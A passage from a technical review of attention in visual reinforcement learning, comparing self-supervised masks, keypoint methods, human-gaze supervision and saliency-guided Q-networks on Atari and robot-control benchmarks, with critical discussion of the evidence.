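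An object that never moves can still satisfy the condition if it sometimes disappears. If a pellet is present in 60% of frames and $d = 1$, the left side is 0.8, well above 0.1. This fits a result from Wu and colleagues. The seven strongest points of their Ms. Pac-Man mask fell mainly on Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts, and when they took ten, the extra points fell on uneaten pellets. Optical flow would have missed the pellets because they don't move.

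Small or faint objects can go unmarked. If the ball's brightness were 0.1, leaving it unmarked would add an error of only 0.01 in each of two cells, less in total than the penalty of 0.1 for marking it. In a real network, one cell covers many pixels and their errors add up, so a ghost of 50 pixels with the same faint contrast would be worth marking. But the threshold applies to each pixel separately, so with $\delta = 0.005$, a difference in brightness below about 0.07 is ignored, however large the object is.

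A bright, moving distractor satisfies the condition as easily as the ball does. The digits of a score display also satisfy it, which is a problem because some of the agents described earlier overfitted by relying on the scoreboard.

If the mask keeps a distractor, the agent is roughly where it would have been without attention, but if the mask drops a useful object, the agent may have to play without seeing it. The reward could correct this mistake if the mask and agent learn together and the reward's gradient reaches the mask generator, but it can't correct a fixed mask.

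*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mask can hide a useful part of the scene without affecting training scores. Blüml and colleagues used a ready-made object detector for Atari rather than learned masks, blacked out everything outside the objects' boxes, and trained PPO agents on what remained. In River Raid, this hid the river, but the masked agents still scored 7,939, about the same as agents that saw the whole screen (7,849). When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the agents that saw everything dropped to 6,689 and the masked agents to 2,904, presumably because the masked agents had memorized the river's course. This is a risk for masks in general, but it has not been measured in Wu's, and Wu's loss might well mark the riverbanks because they scroll down the screen.

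The closest evidence on distractors concerns Transporter. *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability* (Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) added coloured strips to Atari frames at random positions, and Transporter placed many of its keypoints on the strips instead of on the game's static objects. The paper's own method, PermaKey, trains a network to predict the features at each location from those around it, then places keypoints where the predictions are poor. A plain strip that appears throughout the data is easy to predict, so PermaKey placed few keypoints on the strips.

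Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then trained agents for 100,000 steps with each kind of keypoint. They wrote their own version of the agent code because Kulkarni and colleagues had not released theirs.

| Game | Transporter (original) | Transporter (rewritten) | PermaKey | Transporter (rewritten) with strips | PermaKey with strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 999 | 983 | 1,039 | 470 | 575 |
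| Seaquest | 237 | 455 | 520 | 357 | 562 |
| Frostbite | 388 | 264 | 311 | not tested | not tested |

The pictures of the keypoints are more convincing than these scores, which are averages of only three agents and vary a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, PermaKey lost 45% of its score and Transporter lost 52%, which is hardly a clear difference. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the strips hid the fruit from both. The table is also a partial replication of Transporter. The reimplemented version matched the original in Ms. Pac-Man, did much better in Seaquest and did worse in Frostbite.

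A distracting strip should affect Wu's masks less than Transporter's keypoints. Each keypoint that Transporter places on the strip leaves one fewer for the ghosts, whereas a mask can mark both the strip and the ghosts for a little extra penalty. But Wu and colleagues did not test their agents with distractors like these. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in PermaKey, which may place keypoints on a distractor that is hard to predict.

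### Scores on Atari

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained A2C agents with and without the self-supervised mask for ten million steps, with five runs per game. The agents with the mask learned faster and ended with higher average scores in all six games (Carnival, Freeway, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Skiing and Time Pilot). The same happened with ACKTR, a relative of A2C with a more elaborate way of updating the network, in all four games they tried (Carnival, Freeway, Kangaroo and Wizard of Wor).

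They also tested whether the benefit came from the self-supervised training or just from having a mask. They trained an agent with the same mask generator but without $L_{\text{attention}}$, so the mask learned only from reward (top-down attention). In four games, the top-down agents were sometimes better and sometimes worse than ordinary A2C, while the self-supervised agents beat both. Both kinds of masked agent multiply their features by the mask in the same way, so the extra layers alone can't explain the gain.

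Because the mask doesn't depend on a game's reward, one mask might serve several games. Wu and colleagues trained a single mask generator on frames from random play of Asteroids, Assault and Ms. Pac-Man, then froze its weights. A new A2C agent learned each game with this shared mask and did nearly as well as an agent whose mask was trained only on that game. The result also suggests that the mask doesn't need frames from a skilled player, at least in these games.

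Wu and colleagues also tested the mask generator on games it had not been trained on. A generator trained on JourneyEscape helped an agent learn Asteroids, and one trained on Assault helped with Carnival. Both agents clearly beat ordinary A2C, though they still had to learn their policies from scratch, with ten million steps of reward in the new game. Wu and colleagues say the method can generalise to scenes with "similar visual components". A generator that had learned to mark small shapes on a plain background would probably transfer between many Atari games. Two pairs of games are too few to establish how different the scenes can be before the mask stops helping.

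### Does the mask find objects?

Wu and colleagues also compared the masks with known object positions, because higher scores don't show that a mask covers the right things. From each mask, they took as many points as Transporter had keypoints, choosing the strongest and skipping any too close to a stronger one. A point counted as correct if it was near enough to a labelled object. In Transporter's own tests on Ms. Pac-Man, the limit was 7.5% of the frame's width. Recall is the share of objects found, and precision is the share of points that were correct.

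| Game | Transporter recall | Mask recall | Transporter precision | Mask precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Berzerk | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

The mask found more than twice as many objects as Transporter in Ms. Pac-Man, but almost the same number in Frostbite. Transporter's low result in Ms. Pac-Man is surprising because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had judged its keypoints there to be about as good as PermaKey's. Part of the gap may therefore come from how Wu and colleagues trained or scored Transporter. The labels also cover objects in general, not just the ones an agent needs, so we can't use the table to resolve the objection about relevance. Almost half of the mask's points in Ms. Pac-Man were not on a labelled object, although some may have been on pellets, which are useful.

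### How strong is the evidence?

If the mask made no difference, it would come out ahead in all six A2C games only once in 64 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The choice of games might be a better one. Wu and colleagues trained agents on nine games across all their experiments, while Goel and colleagues used 59 and saw a notable improvement with A2C in 26. If the mask helped as often as the flow network of Goel and colleagues, six games picked at random would all improve only about once in 200 times. Either the mask helps in a much larger share of games, or these six games suit it.

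The size of the gain is hard to judge. Wu and colleagues present most of the results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so they give no number for how many steps the mask saves. The curves are plotted against steps of play, not computing time, and don't include the training of the mask.

The agents were also weak players by later standards. None of Wu's curves for Ms. Pac-Man reaches 3,000 points. Kulkarni and colleagues list a human score of 15,693, and a PPO agent without a mask scored 3,174 in the tests by Blüml and colleagues, also after ten million steps. A mask that helps A2C might add less to a stronger algorithm. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, a nearly perfect object mask raised PPO's score in Ms. Pac-Man from 3,174 to 5,880 but made hardly any difference in River Raid or Skiing.

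Wu and colleagues argue that their mask is better than optical flow because flow is reliable only for frames close together, but they did not train an agent with a flow mask, or with a simpler mask that marks pixels that changed since the last frame. They also did not compare their mask with image augmentation, which trains the agent on slightly altered copies of its frames, for example with a few pixels cropped from the edges.

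The second omission matters because augmentation takes little compute and is hard to beat. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, added a wide range of self-supervised losses to SAC and to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Some losses trained the network to rebuild the frame, some to recognise how it had been rotated, and others to predict the next state or the reward. With the same data and augmentation, no loss gave a meaningful improvement over augmentation alone across their tests. Even an automated search for the best combination of losses failed to find one that did. The finding may not carry over to Wu's loss, which reaches the agent through a mask, because their losses trained the network's features directly, but it does suggest that plain A2C is too weak a baseline.

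Wu's tests show faster learning with the mask in a familiar scene. They can't show whether the mask makes an agent more robust, because none of them changed a game's background or colours after training.

### Later self-supervised attention

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Wu's results by late 2026. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the method among other attention modules, but researchers have mostly moved to different architectures and baselines.

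In *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need*, Khan, Srivatsa and colleagues (2021) asked whether motion masks still help when the network already produces good features. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict facts about an Atari game from the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. Feeding CLIP both the full frame and a masked frame worked slightly better than feeding it the full frame twice. The difference was not significant and varied by game, with the largest gains in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They trained no agents, so the study doesn't measure learning speed, but it suggests that attention helps less when the features are already good.

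Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the idea behind PermaKey with a newer kind of network. They cut each frame into a 12 × 12 grid of patches and train a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a whole image from a random quarter of its patches. They then ask it to rebuild each patch $X_{ij}$ from the surrounding ones. With patches of $p \times p$ pixels, the score of a patch is the error of this reconstruction $\hat Y_{ij}$:

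$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{p^2}\,\lVert X_{ij} - \hat Y_{ij}\rVert^2$$

The agent receives only the high-scoring patches, and the number of patches can change from frame to frame. Jiang and Weng report that, when experience was limited, agents learned more efficiently this way than with competing methods.

The high-scoring patches contained the ghosts, the submarine and the fish, but also the score and the number of lives left. A patch that always looks the same, such as one showing a game's fixed background, gets a low score because the decoder can redraw it from its position alone. The method therefore shares the main blind spot of Wu's loss, even though it never compares two frames.

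A more recent method, *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), does use reward. It compares moments that look alike but lead to different returns, because whatever differs between them probably matters. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a ball in two nearly identical images but goes on to grasp it only once. The background is the same in both images, so it can't explain the different outcomes, but the gripper's position might.

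Their attention map is a single soft oval, described by five numbers for its position and shape, which multiplies the features. For each stored frame, the method searches for 16 similar ones and picks one that led to a higher return (+) and one that led to a lower return (−). If $D$ measures how different two frames look after the oval has weighted their features, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; D(z, z_+) - D(z, z_-) + \alpha\big)$$

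where $z$ stands for the weighted features of a frame. The loss falls to zero when the frame looks more like the better one than the worse one by at least the margin $\alpha$. Its gradient moves the oval without changing the convolutional features underneath.

This loss would not consistently push the oval toward a moving strip that has no effect on the return, which answers the main objection to self-supervised masks. Lee and colleagues tested the method with PPO and SAC on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They report that agents needed 2.52 times less experience in the best case, and that some learned tasks that the same algorithm could not learn without the method. The method needs returns that vary during training, so it can't help until some attempts go better than others. One oval also can't cover two distant objects without covering everything between them.

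## What does human gaze add as a training signal?

A self-supervised mask keeps whatever tends to change between frames, whether or not the agent needs it. A skilled player's gaze is a better guide to what matters, which makes it a natural standard for judging attention learned without labels, but recording it requires an eye tracker. Nearly all the reported gains from gaze come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recorded human play, usually by copying the player's actions. There is much less evidence that gaze helps in reinforcement learning.

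### Recording where players look

Most of the Atari work uses one public dataset, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). It contains 117 hours of play by four amateur players on 20 games, with about 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze positions. The eye tracker took 1,000 readings a second, and its average error was less than 1% of the screen's width.

The game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down ran it at 20 frames a second, a third of normal speed. People take about a quarter of a second to react, so at full speed each recorded action would belong to a frame about 17 frames earlier. Slowing the game reduced this mismatch and gave players time to look at everything they needed. However, the totals average about 19 frames a second, which suggests that players held keys down most of the time, so some actions could still be about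 five frames late.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a network for each game to predict a gaze map from four consecutive frames. They scored each map by how reliably it ranked places where people looked above places where they didn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The networks averaged 0.97, while optical flow scored between 0.61 and 0.77, so motion alone predicts gaze poorly.

### Gaze as a mask

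*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) had already used predicted gaze to train imitators on eight games. Its policy network averages two channels, one that receives the whole frame and one that receives the frame multiplied by the gaze map. The first channel keeps objects visible even when nobody looks at them.

| Game | Imitation | Imitation with gaze | DQN after 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
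| Breakout | 1.6 | 19.9 | 401 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Enduro | 240 | 296 | 302 |
| River Raid | 2,420 | 3,339 | 8,316 |
| Seaquest | 252 | 789 | 5,286 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,070 | 1,755 | 2,311 |
| Centipede | 5,543 | 9,515 | 8,309 |
| Venture | 363 | 468 | 380 |

Gaze raised the score in every game, and each imitator learned from fewer than 225,000 frames. One reason may be that gaze reveals what the player was trying to do. When two identical enemies are on screen in Seaquest, the frame doesn't show which one the player is dealing with, but the player's gaze does. This benefit is specific to imitation, because an agent that learns from reward doesn't have to work out a player's intention.

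Part of the gain may come from motion information rather than gaze itself. The policy network receives one frame, while the gaze network receives four frames and optical flow, so the gaze mask can provide the policy with information about motion. A plain imitator can't determine the ball's direction from a single frame of Breakout, the game with by far the largest relative gain. In the larger test on Atari-HEAD, the same method raised scores by an average of 115% across 20 games, but by about 61% when Breakout is excluded.

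In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether AGIL's larger network also contributes to its gain. They kept AGIL's two channels but fed the whole frame to both. This version also beat plain imitation, so some of AGIL's gain comes from the larger network.

### Gaze as a loss

Saran and colleagues' own method needs no gaze map during play. It collapses the last convolutional layer to one number per position and applies softmax to get a map $p$. An added loss then compares this map with the gaze map $g$:

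$$L_{\text{gaze}} = \sum_i g_i \log\frac{g_i}{p_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Suppose a person looks only at the first of four positions. The loss is 0 if $p = (1,0,0,0)$ and 0.69 if $p = (0.5,0.5,0,0)$. Saran and colleagues wanted to penalise the agent only for missing what the person looked at, because people also use things they remember or see from the corner of the eye. But the weights in $p$ add up to one, so putting weight on anything else still increases the loss. The method still restricts the agent less than a mask does, because the features go on to the next layer without being multiplied by the map.

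With 15 minutes of play per game, the loss raised scores by 95% on average over plain copying, compared with 10% for AGIL. Saran and colleagues also tried the loss with T-REX, which infers a reward function from ranked recordings and then trains a PPO agent on it. The average gain was 390%, with a standard error of 204 points. In this experiment, gaze shaped the reward function used for reinforcement learning, not the agent's policy network.

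In a third setting, where the imitator had to infer the player's actions from the frames, a map of what had moved replaced the gaze map. Motion helped too, but gaze helped more on average. This compares gaze directly with a label-free signal, although a map of moving pixels is cruder than a learned mask.

A later retest, *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller gains. It collected new gaze data for 15 Atari games and trained eight agents per method and game. Its loss is the squared difference between the network's activation map and a gaze mask, which combines gaze from the current frame and from shortly before and after it. It also tested a version of each game that shows the player's previous action on the screen, so an imitator can learn to just repeat that action. The table gives average gains over plain copying.

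| Method | Uses gaze | Normal games | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL (gaze map as an extra input) | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Saran and colleagues' loss | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The gain from the same loss probably fell from 95% to 1.4% because the data and the baseline were different. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' plain imitator scored 6.8 in Breakout, compared with 1.6 in the AGIL tests, and even a small improvement on a very low score can be a large percentage gain.

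OREO finds objects without labels and randomly hides whole objects during training, so the imitator can't depend on any single one. It did as well as GABRIL in the normal games. Gaze had a clear advantage only when the screen contained a misleading clue, which people ignored. The two methods together did better than either alone, so gaze seems to add something that OREO doesn't provide.

### Gaze in robot learning

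Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar loss to robots in *GazeAct*. They recorded the gaze of 20 people as they steered a robot by watching its camera feed, and collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. They then trained a vision-language-action model to copy the demonstrations, with a loss that pulled its attention towards the operator's gaze. Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains in every task.

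On six of the tasks, they compared gaze with other targets for the model's attention.

| Target for attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The existing model provided more than half of the gain without any new eye tracking, although it was designed to estimate human gaze. Making the loss ten times stronger than the best setting reduced success to 58.0%, slightly below the baseline, and a far stronger loss reduced it to 38.0%.

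*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that training raised the overlap between a model's ten most attended patches and human gaze from 19% to 51%. The loss therefore changed the model's attention, but only the robot's success rate can show whether the change was useful.

### Do agents come to look where people look?

If good play requires attention like a person's, agents' attention should become more human-like as they improve, even without gaze data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, tested this with PPO agents on six Atari games. They compared the agents' blur-based saliency maps with the output of a gaze network trained on Atari-HEAD, using 100 frames per game. They measured the correlation between the two maps and the divergence used in Saran and colleagues' loss,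 which is most sensitive to places where a person would look but the agent's map shows little saliency.

The average correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. For comparison, the gaze network's predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56. The maps of PPO agents trained from different random starts correlated with each other at 0.92, so the trained agents attended much more like one another than like people.

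Similarity to gaze also rose with the score. Over ten stages of training, the correlation between the two averaged 0.81 in the five games where agents scored at all. But many things improve together during training, so Guo and colleagues' control is useful here. It measured similarity to an optical-flow map, which tracked the score almost as well as similarity to gaze did in Breakout (0.64 against 0.66). The results were also fairly close in Ms. Pac-Man (0.82 against 0.91) and Freeway (0.77 against 0.88). In these games, an agent and a person may attend to the same places simply because both need to follow the moving objects. In Frostbite and Seaquest, only similarity to gaze tracked the score, so gaze carried some information beyond motion there.

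An agent can also attend to the right places and still make a bad decision. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like than usual just before they lost a life. In one example, the map marked both Pac-Man and the ghost, as a person's would, but the agent still ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before failures, and the agent's map missed the enemy. Guo and colleagues suggest using this difference to separate failures of perception from failures of policy.

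Among fully trained agents that used other algorithms, those with more human-like maps also tended to score higher (an average correlation of 0.63). This still doesn't show that having more human-like maps made them play better. To find out, researchers have to make an agent's attention more like a person's and see whether it earns more reward.

### A test with reinforcement learning

Krauss and Yairi (2025) ran such a test in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* and also found a way to derive attention from human play without eye tracking. Using the frames and actions in Atari-HEAD, they trained a mask so that a second network could still predict the player's action from the masked features. They filled the hidden positions with features from an unrelated frame, which pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1. The resulting masks matched maps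 of the players' recent gaze better than masks derived from a trained agent's play did (3.26 against 2.49, where 1 is chance).

They then held the masks fixed and trained an improved DQN agent on six games for 10 million frames, with three runs per game. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of the agent without a mask.

| Mask | Features kept | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
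| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| Derived from human actions | 16% | 1.10 |
| Predicted from recent gaze | 16% | 0.52 |
| Opposite of the action-derived mask | 84% | 0.68 |

The 10% gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.238), and the gaze mask roughly halved the score. The test put gaze at a disadvantage because the mask removed everything outside the predicted area, with no second channel for the full frame. Krauss and Yairi note that a softer use of gaze might work better.

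The action-derived mask may also have an unfair advantage. It was trained to help another network predict the player's action, so its shape could reveal the likely action, much as a single pixel revealed the digit in Jethani and colleagues' experiment. An agent using this mask might partly be imitating the human player. Giving another agent the predicted action without the mask would help show how much of the gain comes from imitation.

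### When an agent should look elsewhere

Guo and colleagues found that human players rarely looked at things that matter only in the long run. The saliency maps of PPO agents with a high discount factor, which gives more weight to distant rewards, highlighted the oxygen bar in Seaquest and the number of lives in Breakout. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 made the maps more human-like and raised the Seaquest score by 15%, so focusing on immediate threats can help. But a strict gaze mask would usually hide the oxygen bar. People can remember what they saw a few seconds ago, while an agent that receives only four frames has to see the bar to know when to surface.

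Some differences come from human eyes and reactions. In Krauss and Yairi's maps, people playing Space Invaders looked mainly at the aliens and seldom at their own cannon, which they could presumably track without looking directly at it. In Enduro, they looked far down the road, perhaps because they needed more time to react. *AGIL*'s second channel allows for such cases. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) instead adds a gating network that determines whether to use the predicted gaze.

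A beginner also gets into situations that a skilled player avoids, and there is no recorded gaze for these. A gaze network can still produce a map, but we can't judge whether the map is right from the network's accuracy on human frames. The same uncertainty affects Guo and colleagues' comparison, since their "human" maps for the agents' frames were predictions. Self-supervised masks avoid this problem because they can be learned from the agent's own frames, including those from random play.

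These methods need fairly little gaze data. In the *AGIL* tests, 15 minutes of play were enough to predict gaze well in most games, and GABRIL still worked reasonably well in two games with a fifth of its gaze data. But gaze differs between people, and when Zhang and colleagues tested a gaze network on a different player, its correlation with real gaze fell from 0.478 to 0.387.

For robots with several cameras, the operator's gaze also has to be transferred from the displayed view to the others. In *GazeAct*, this failed for 20% to 30% of the wrist-camera targets. Pani and colleagues replaced those targets with the centre of the image, although using only central targets had made the robot perform worse.

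Two alternatives use the idea of gaze without recording eye movements. Lee and colleagues derive their "gaze" from differences in return, so it isn't limited to situations a skilled player reaches. *ActGaze* (2026) learns a gaze-like map from counterfactual changes to the image, freezes the network that predicts it, and trains the robot policy's attention to match the map.

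## Can an agent's own saliency map improve its training?

An agent's saliency map can be computed for any frame, whereas gaze data exist only for frames where gaze was recorded. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) used such maps as a training signal. The resulting agents performed much better than earlier ones when the scene changed after training. The reason is less clear, because the maps from early in training come from a network that has learned almost nothing.

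### Two losses from one map

Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) can extend any algorithm that learns Q-values, and Bertoin and colleagues built the method on SAC. An encoder $f$ turns the image $s$ into features. One part of the network uses these features to compute Q-values, and another uses them to choose actions. SGQN adds a decoder $D$ that turns the features into a map the size of the image.

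The agent first makes a saliency map of $Q(s,a)$ by guided backpropagation. It sets the highest-ranked entries to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives a mask $M(s,a)$. The input is three stacked colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. The mask keeps the top 5% of these numbers (about 3,200) in three of the five main tasks and the top 2% in the other two.

The consistency loss compares the Q-value of the full image with that of the masked one:

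$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M(s,a),\,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the Q-value is 50 for the full image and 44 for the masked one, the loss is 36. Training reduces this loss by making the Q-value depend less on the masked pixels.

The mask-prediction loss uses an altered copy of the image, $\tau(s)$, made by blending the frame with a random photograph. From the features of this copy, the decoder has to predict the mask of the original image:

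$$L_M = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\text{BCE}\big(D(f(\tau(s)),a),\; M(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ for a pixel when the decoder gives probability $p$ to its correct value. Where the mask is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to produce features that still locate the salient pixels when a photograph partly covers the scene.

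One training step goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, stores the result, and draws a batch of 128 past transitions.
2. It computes the saliency maps of their Q-values and turns them into masks.
3. It updates the encoder and the Q-value layers to reduce $L_Q + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Q$ is SAC's usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency.
4. It updates the policy as in ordinary SAC.
5. On every second step, it alters the images and updates the encoder and decoder to reduce $L_M$.

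The masks exist only to train the network. Unlike the agents of Wu and colleagues, an SGQN agent acts from the full image.

### Scores in changed scenes

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on five tasks from Hansen and Wang's benchmark, always with the same background, and ran each method five times. The easier test put natural images behind the scene, and the harder one also replaced the ground and removed the shadows. They compared SGQN mainly with SODA and SVEA. SODA, Hansen and Wang's method, trains the encoder to give similar features for a frame and its altered copy. SVEA also trains the Q-value on altered frames. All three methods used the same blended photographs. The maximum score is 1,000.

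| Task | Best rival, easier test | SGQN, easier test | Best rival, harder test | SGQN, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 828 | 910 | 385 | 739 |
| Walker, standing | 966 | 955 | 747 | 851 |
| Ball in cup | 939 | 950 | 498 | 782 |
| Cartpole | 753 | 761 | 403 | 544 |
| Finger spin | 783 | 956 | 309 | 822 |
| Best average for one method | 836 | 906 | 468 | 748 |

SGQN's advantage is small in the easier test, except in finger spin and walking, and large in every task of the harder test. The advantage remained when the agent repeated each action the same number of times in all tasks, with average scores on the harder test of 688 for SGQN and 437 for SVEA.

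Bertoin and colleagues still had to choose how many pixels to keep, which they did by looking at maps for each task. Keeping 5% instead of 2% lowered the harder Cartpole score by about a fifth but made no real difference in ball in cup. A researcher who can judge which setting looks right already has some idea of which pixels matter.

### What each loss contributes

The ablation, which trains agents with only one of the losses, separates two effects that the main results combine.

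| Agent | Training scene | Easier test | Harder test | Share of training score kept in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| Consistency only | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
| Mask prediction only | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| Both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

Mask prediction accounts for the whole improvement in the training scene. Adding the consistency loss to it leaves the training score unchanged but doubles the score in the harder test. If the gains over SAC from each loss alone added up, the agent with both losses would score 611. It scores higher, so each loss seems to make the other more useful.

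Plain SAC learned some of these tasks badly even without distractions. In ball in cup, its training score was 284 with a spread of 329 between runs, which suggests that some runs hardly learned the task. Part of SGQN's benefit is therefore faster and more reliable learning. SGQN took about 15 hours per run to train, compared with 5 for SAC. The agent with only the consistency loss also took about 5 hours, so computing the maps doesn't account for most of the extra time.

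Much of the remaining gain comes from image augmentation. Blending photographs into the training frames prepares an encoder for tests that put natural images behind the scene. SODA and SVEA use this augmentation without saliency and scored 430 and 468 in the harder test. By that comparison, augmentation accounts for roughly half of the rise from 126 to 748. It can't account for the whole rise, because the consistency loss uses no altered photographs and still nearly tripled SAC's score. An agent that combined SODA and SVEA scored 401, less than with either alone.

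But hiding 95% of an image is also a form of augmentation, and Bertoin and colleagues liken the consistency loss to SVEA with a mask in place of a photograph. They did not train a control agent with masks that keep a random 5% of the input. If such an agent did nearly as well, the benefit would come from hiding most of the image, not from saliency.

### Why a doubtful map can still help

The method needs early masks that are good enough to learn from, which Bertoin and colleagues argue is a modest requirement. They expect the first maps to look random, so the masks keep pixels scattered over the whole frame. Because neighbouring pixels are so similar, these scattered pixels are enough to estimate the Q-value. As the estimates improve, the maps get sharper and provide better targets for mask prediction, which in turn improves the features.

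This explains why the agent can learn despite bad early masks, but not why it should end up relying on the right pixels. In a version of Song and colleagues' linear example, the consistency loss strengthens whichever dependence is already stronger. Suppose that the position of the walker's body, $p$, and a pattern on the floor, $b$, always agree during training, and both equal 1 in the current frame. If the agent starts with $Q = 0.7p + 0.3b$, the mask keeps $p$, which has the larger gradient. The masked Q-value is 0.7 and the consistency loss is 0.09. Training can remove this loss, without changing the Q-value of the full image, by moving all the weight to $p$. If the agent instead starts with $Q = 0.3p + 0.7b$, the loss is the same, but the mask keeps $b$, and training can remove the loss by moving all the weight to the floor pattern.

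Random sampling also works less well for small objects. A ball covering 30 pixels takes up 270 numbers across the three colour frames, and a random 2% mask keeps about five. With the consistency loss alone, training scores in ball in cup varied widely (755, with a spread of 261), whereas agents with mask prediction scored about 970 with hardly any spread. These results are consistent with the worry about early masks, though other explanations are possible.

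Guided backpropagation may help here because of the same flaw that makes it a poor explanation. The sanity checks suggested that its maps outline whatever is in the picture, even when the network is untrained. If so, SGQN's first masks already trace the edges of the walker or the cup, which stand out against a fairly plain scene. A training target only has to mark something worth attending to, even if it doesn't describe the network correctly, and in these tasks the moving body is nearly always the right choice.

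Mask prediction could then favour the body further, because a strong outline is easier to recover than a faint background texture when a photograph is overlaid on the image. This would explain why the two losses work so well together, but nobody has shown it directly. Bertoin and colleagues say that other saliency methods would also work, but they trained all their agents with guided backpropagation. Comparing an agent trained with an edge detector's output to one trained with ordinary gradients, which passed the sanity checks, would show whether the agent's own saliency matters.

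Independent tests partly support the idea that SGQN mainly learns to pick out a body in the middle of the screen. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms using common code and five runs per task. SGQN was ineffective at indoor navigation from a first-person view, where the image is full of objects and doesn't show the agent. It also did worse in driving scenes for a similar reason. It did best when the researchers moved the camera in tasks with a robotic hand. Nearly every other method failed when the camera's position, angle and field of view changed a lot. Yuan and colleagues suggest that saliency made the agent more sensitive to the shape and position of objects, which is plausible but untested.

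### Is the agent "interpretable by design"?

Bertoin and colleagues call SGQN "interpretable by design" because the decoder predicts the saliency map in the same forward pass that produces the action, so a user gets a map at every step without extra backward passes. Their figures show predicted maps close to the real ones, even in the harder test scenes, with the marked pixels mostly on the body the agent controls.

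The decoder's map estimates a guided backpropagation map, so it has that method's weaknesses as well as its own errors. It also describes the Q-value, not the choice of action. The agent acts from the full image, so a region that is dark on the map can still affect its behaviour.

Training an agent to produce sharp maps also makes those maps weaker evidence of what it uses. When an ordinary agent has a clean map centred on the walker, the map is some evidence that the agent uses the walker, but SGQN agents have clean maps partly because the losses reward them. Bertoin and colleagues recognise this and cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They therefore checked two tasks with Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion, which they had not used in training, and again found that the maps mostly highlighted the relevant objects. Only the occlusion maps are an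 independent check, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, and SGQN's training already uses guided backpropagation. The researchers judged the occlusion maps by eye.

A better argument for the claim is that the consistency loss changes the agent to fit the map. If the Q-value is the same with 95% of the input hidden, the remaining pixels are enough to produce it, which few post-hoc maps can guarantee. A user could test this by comparing the Q-values with and without the mask in new scenes, but Bertoin and colleagues don't report that comparison. Even if the two matched perfectly, the shape of the mask may itself reveal the value, which is the leak Jethani and colleagues described.

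*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents' saliency maps matched the task-relevant parts of the image in the harder test. SGQN got 0.463 and SVEA 0.462 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. SGQN was slightly ahead on AUC, which doesn't depend on a single cutoff, by 0.862 to 0.833. The paper was promoting a rival method, but the result is still awkward for SGQN, because its maps in new scenes were hardly more accurate than those of SVEA, which had no saliency training. SGQN's much higher task scores must then come from something that this comparison of maps doesn't capture.

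### Saliency on the altered image too

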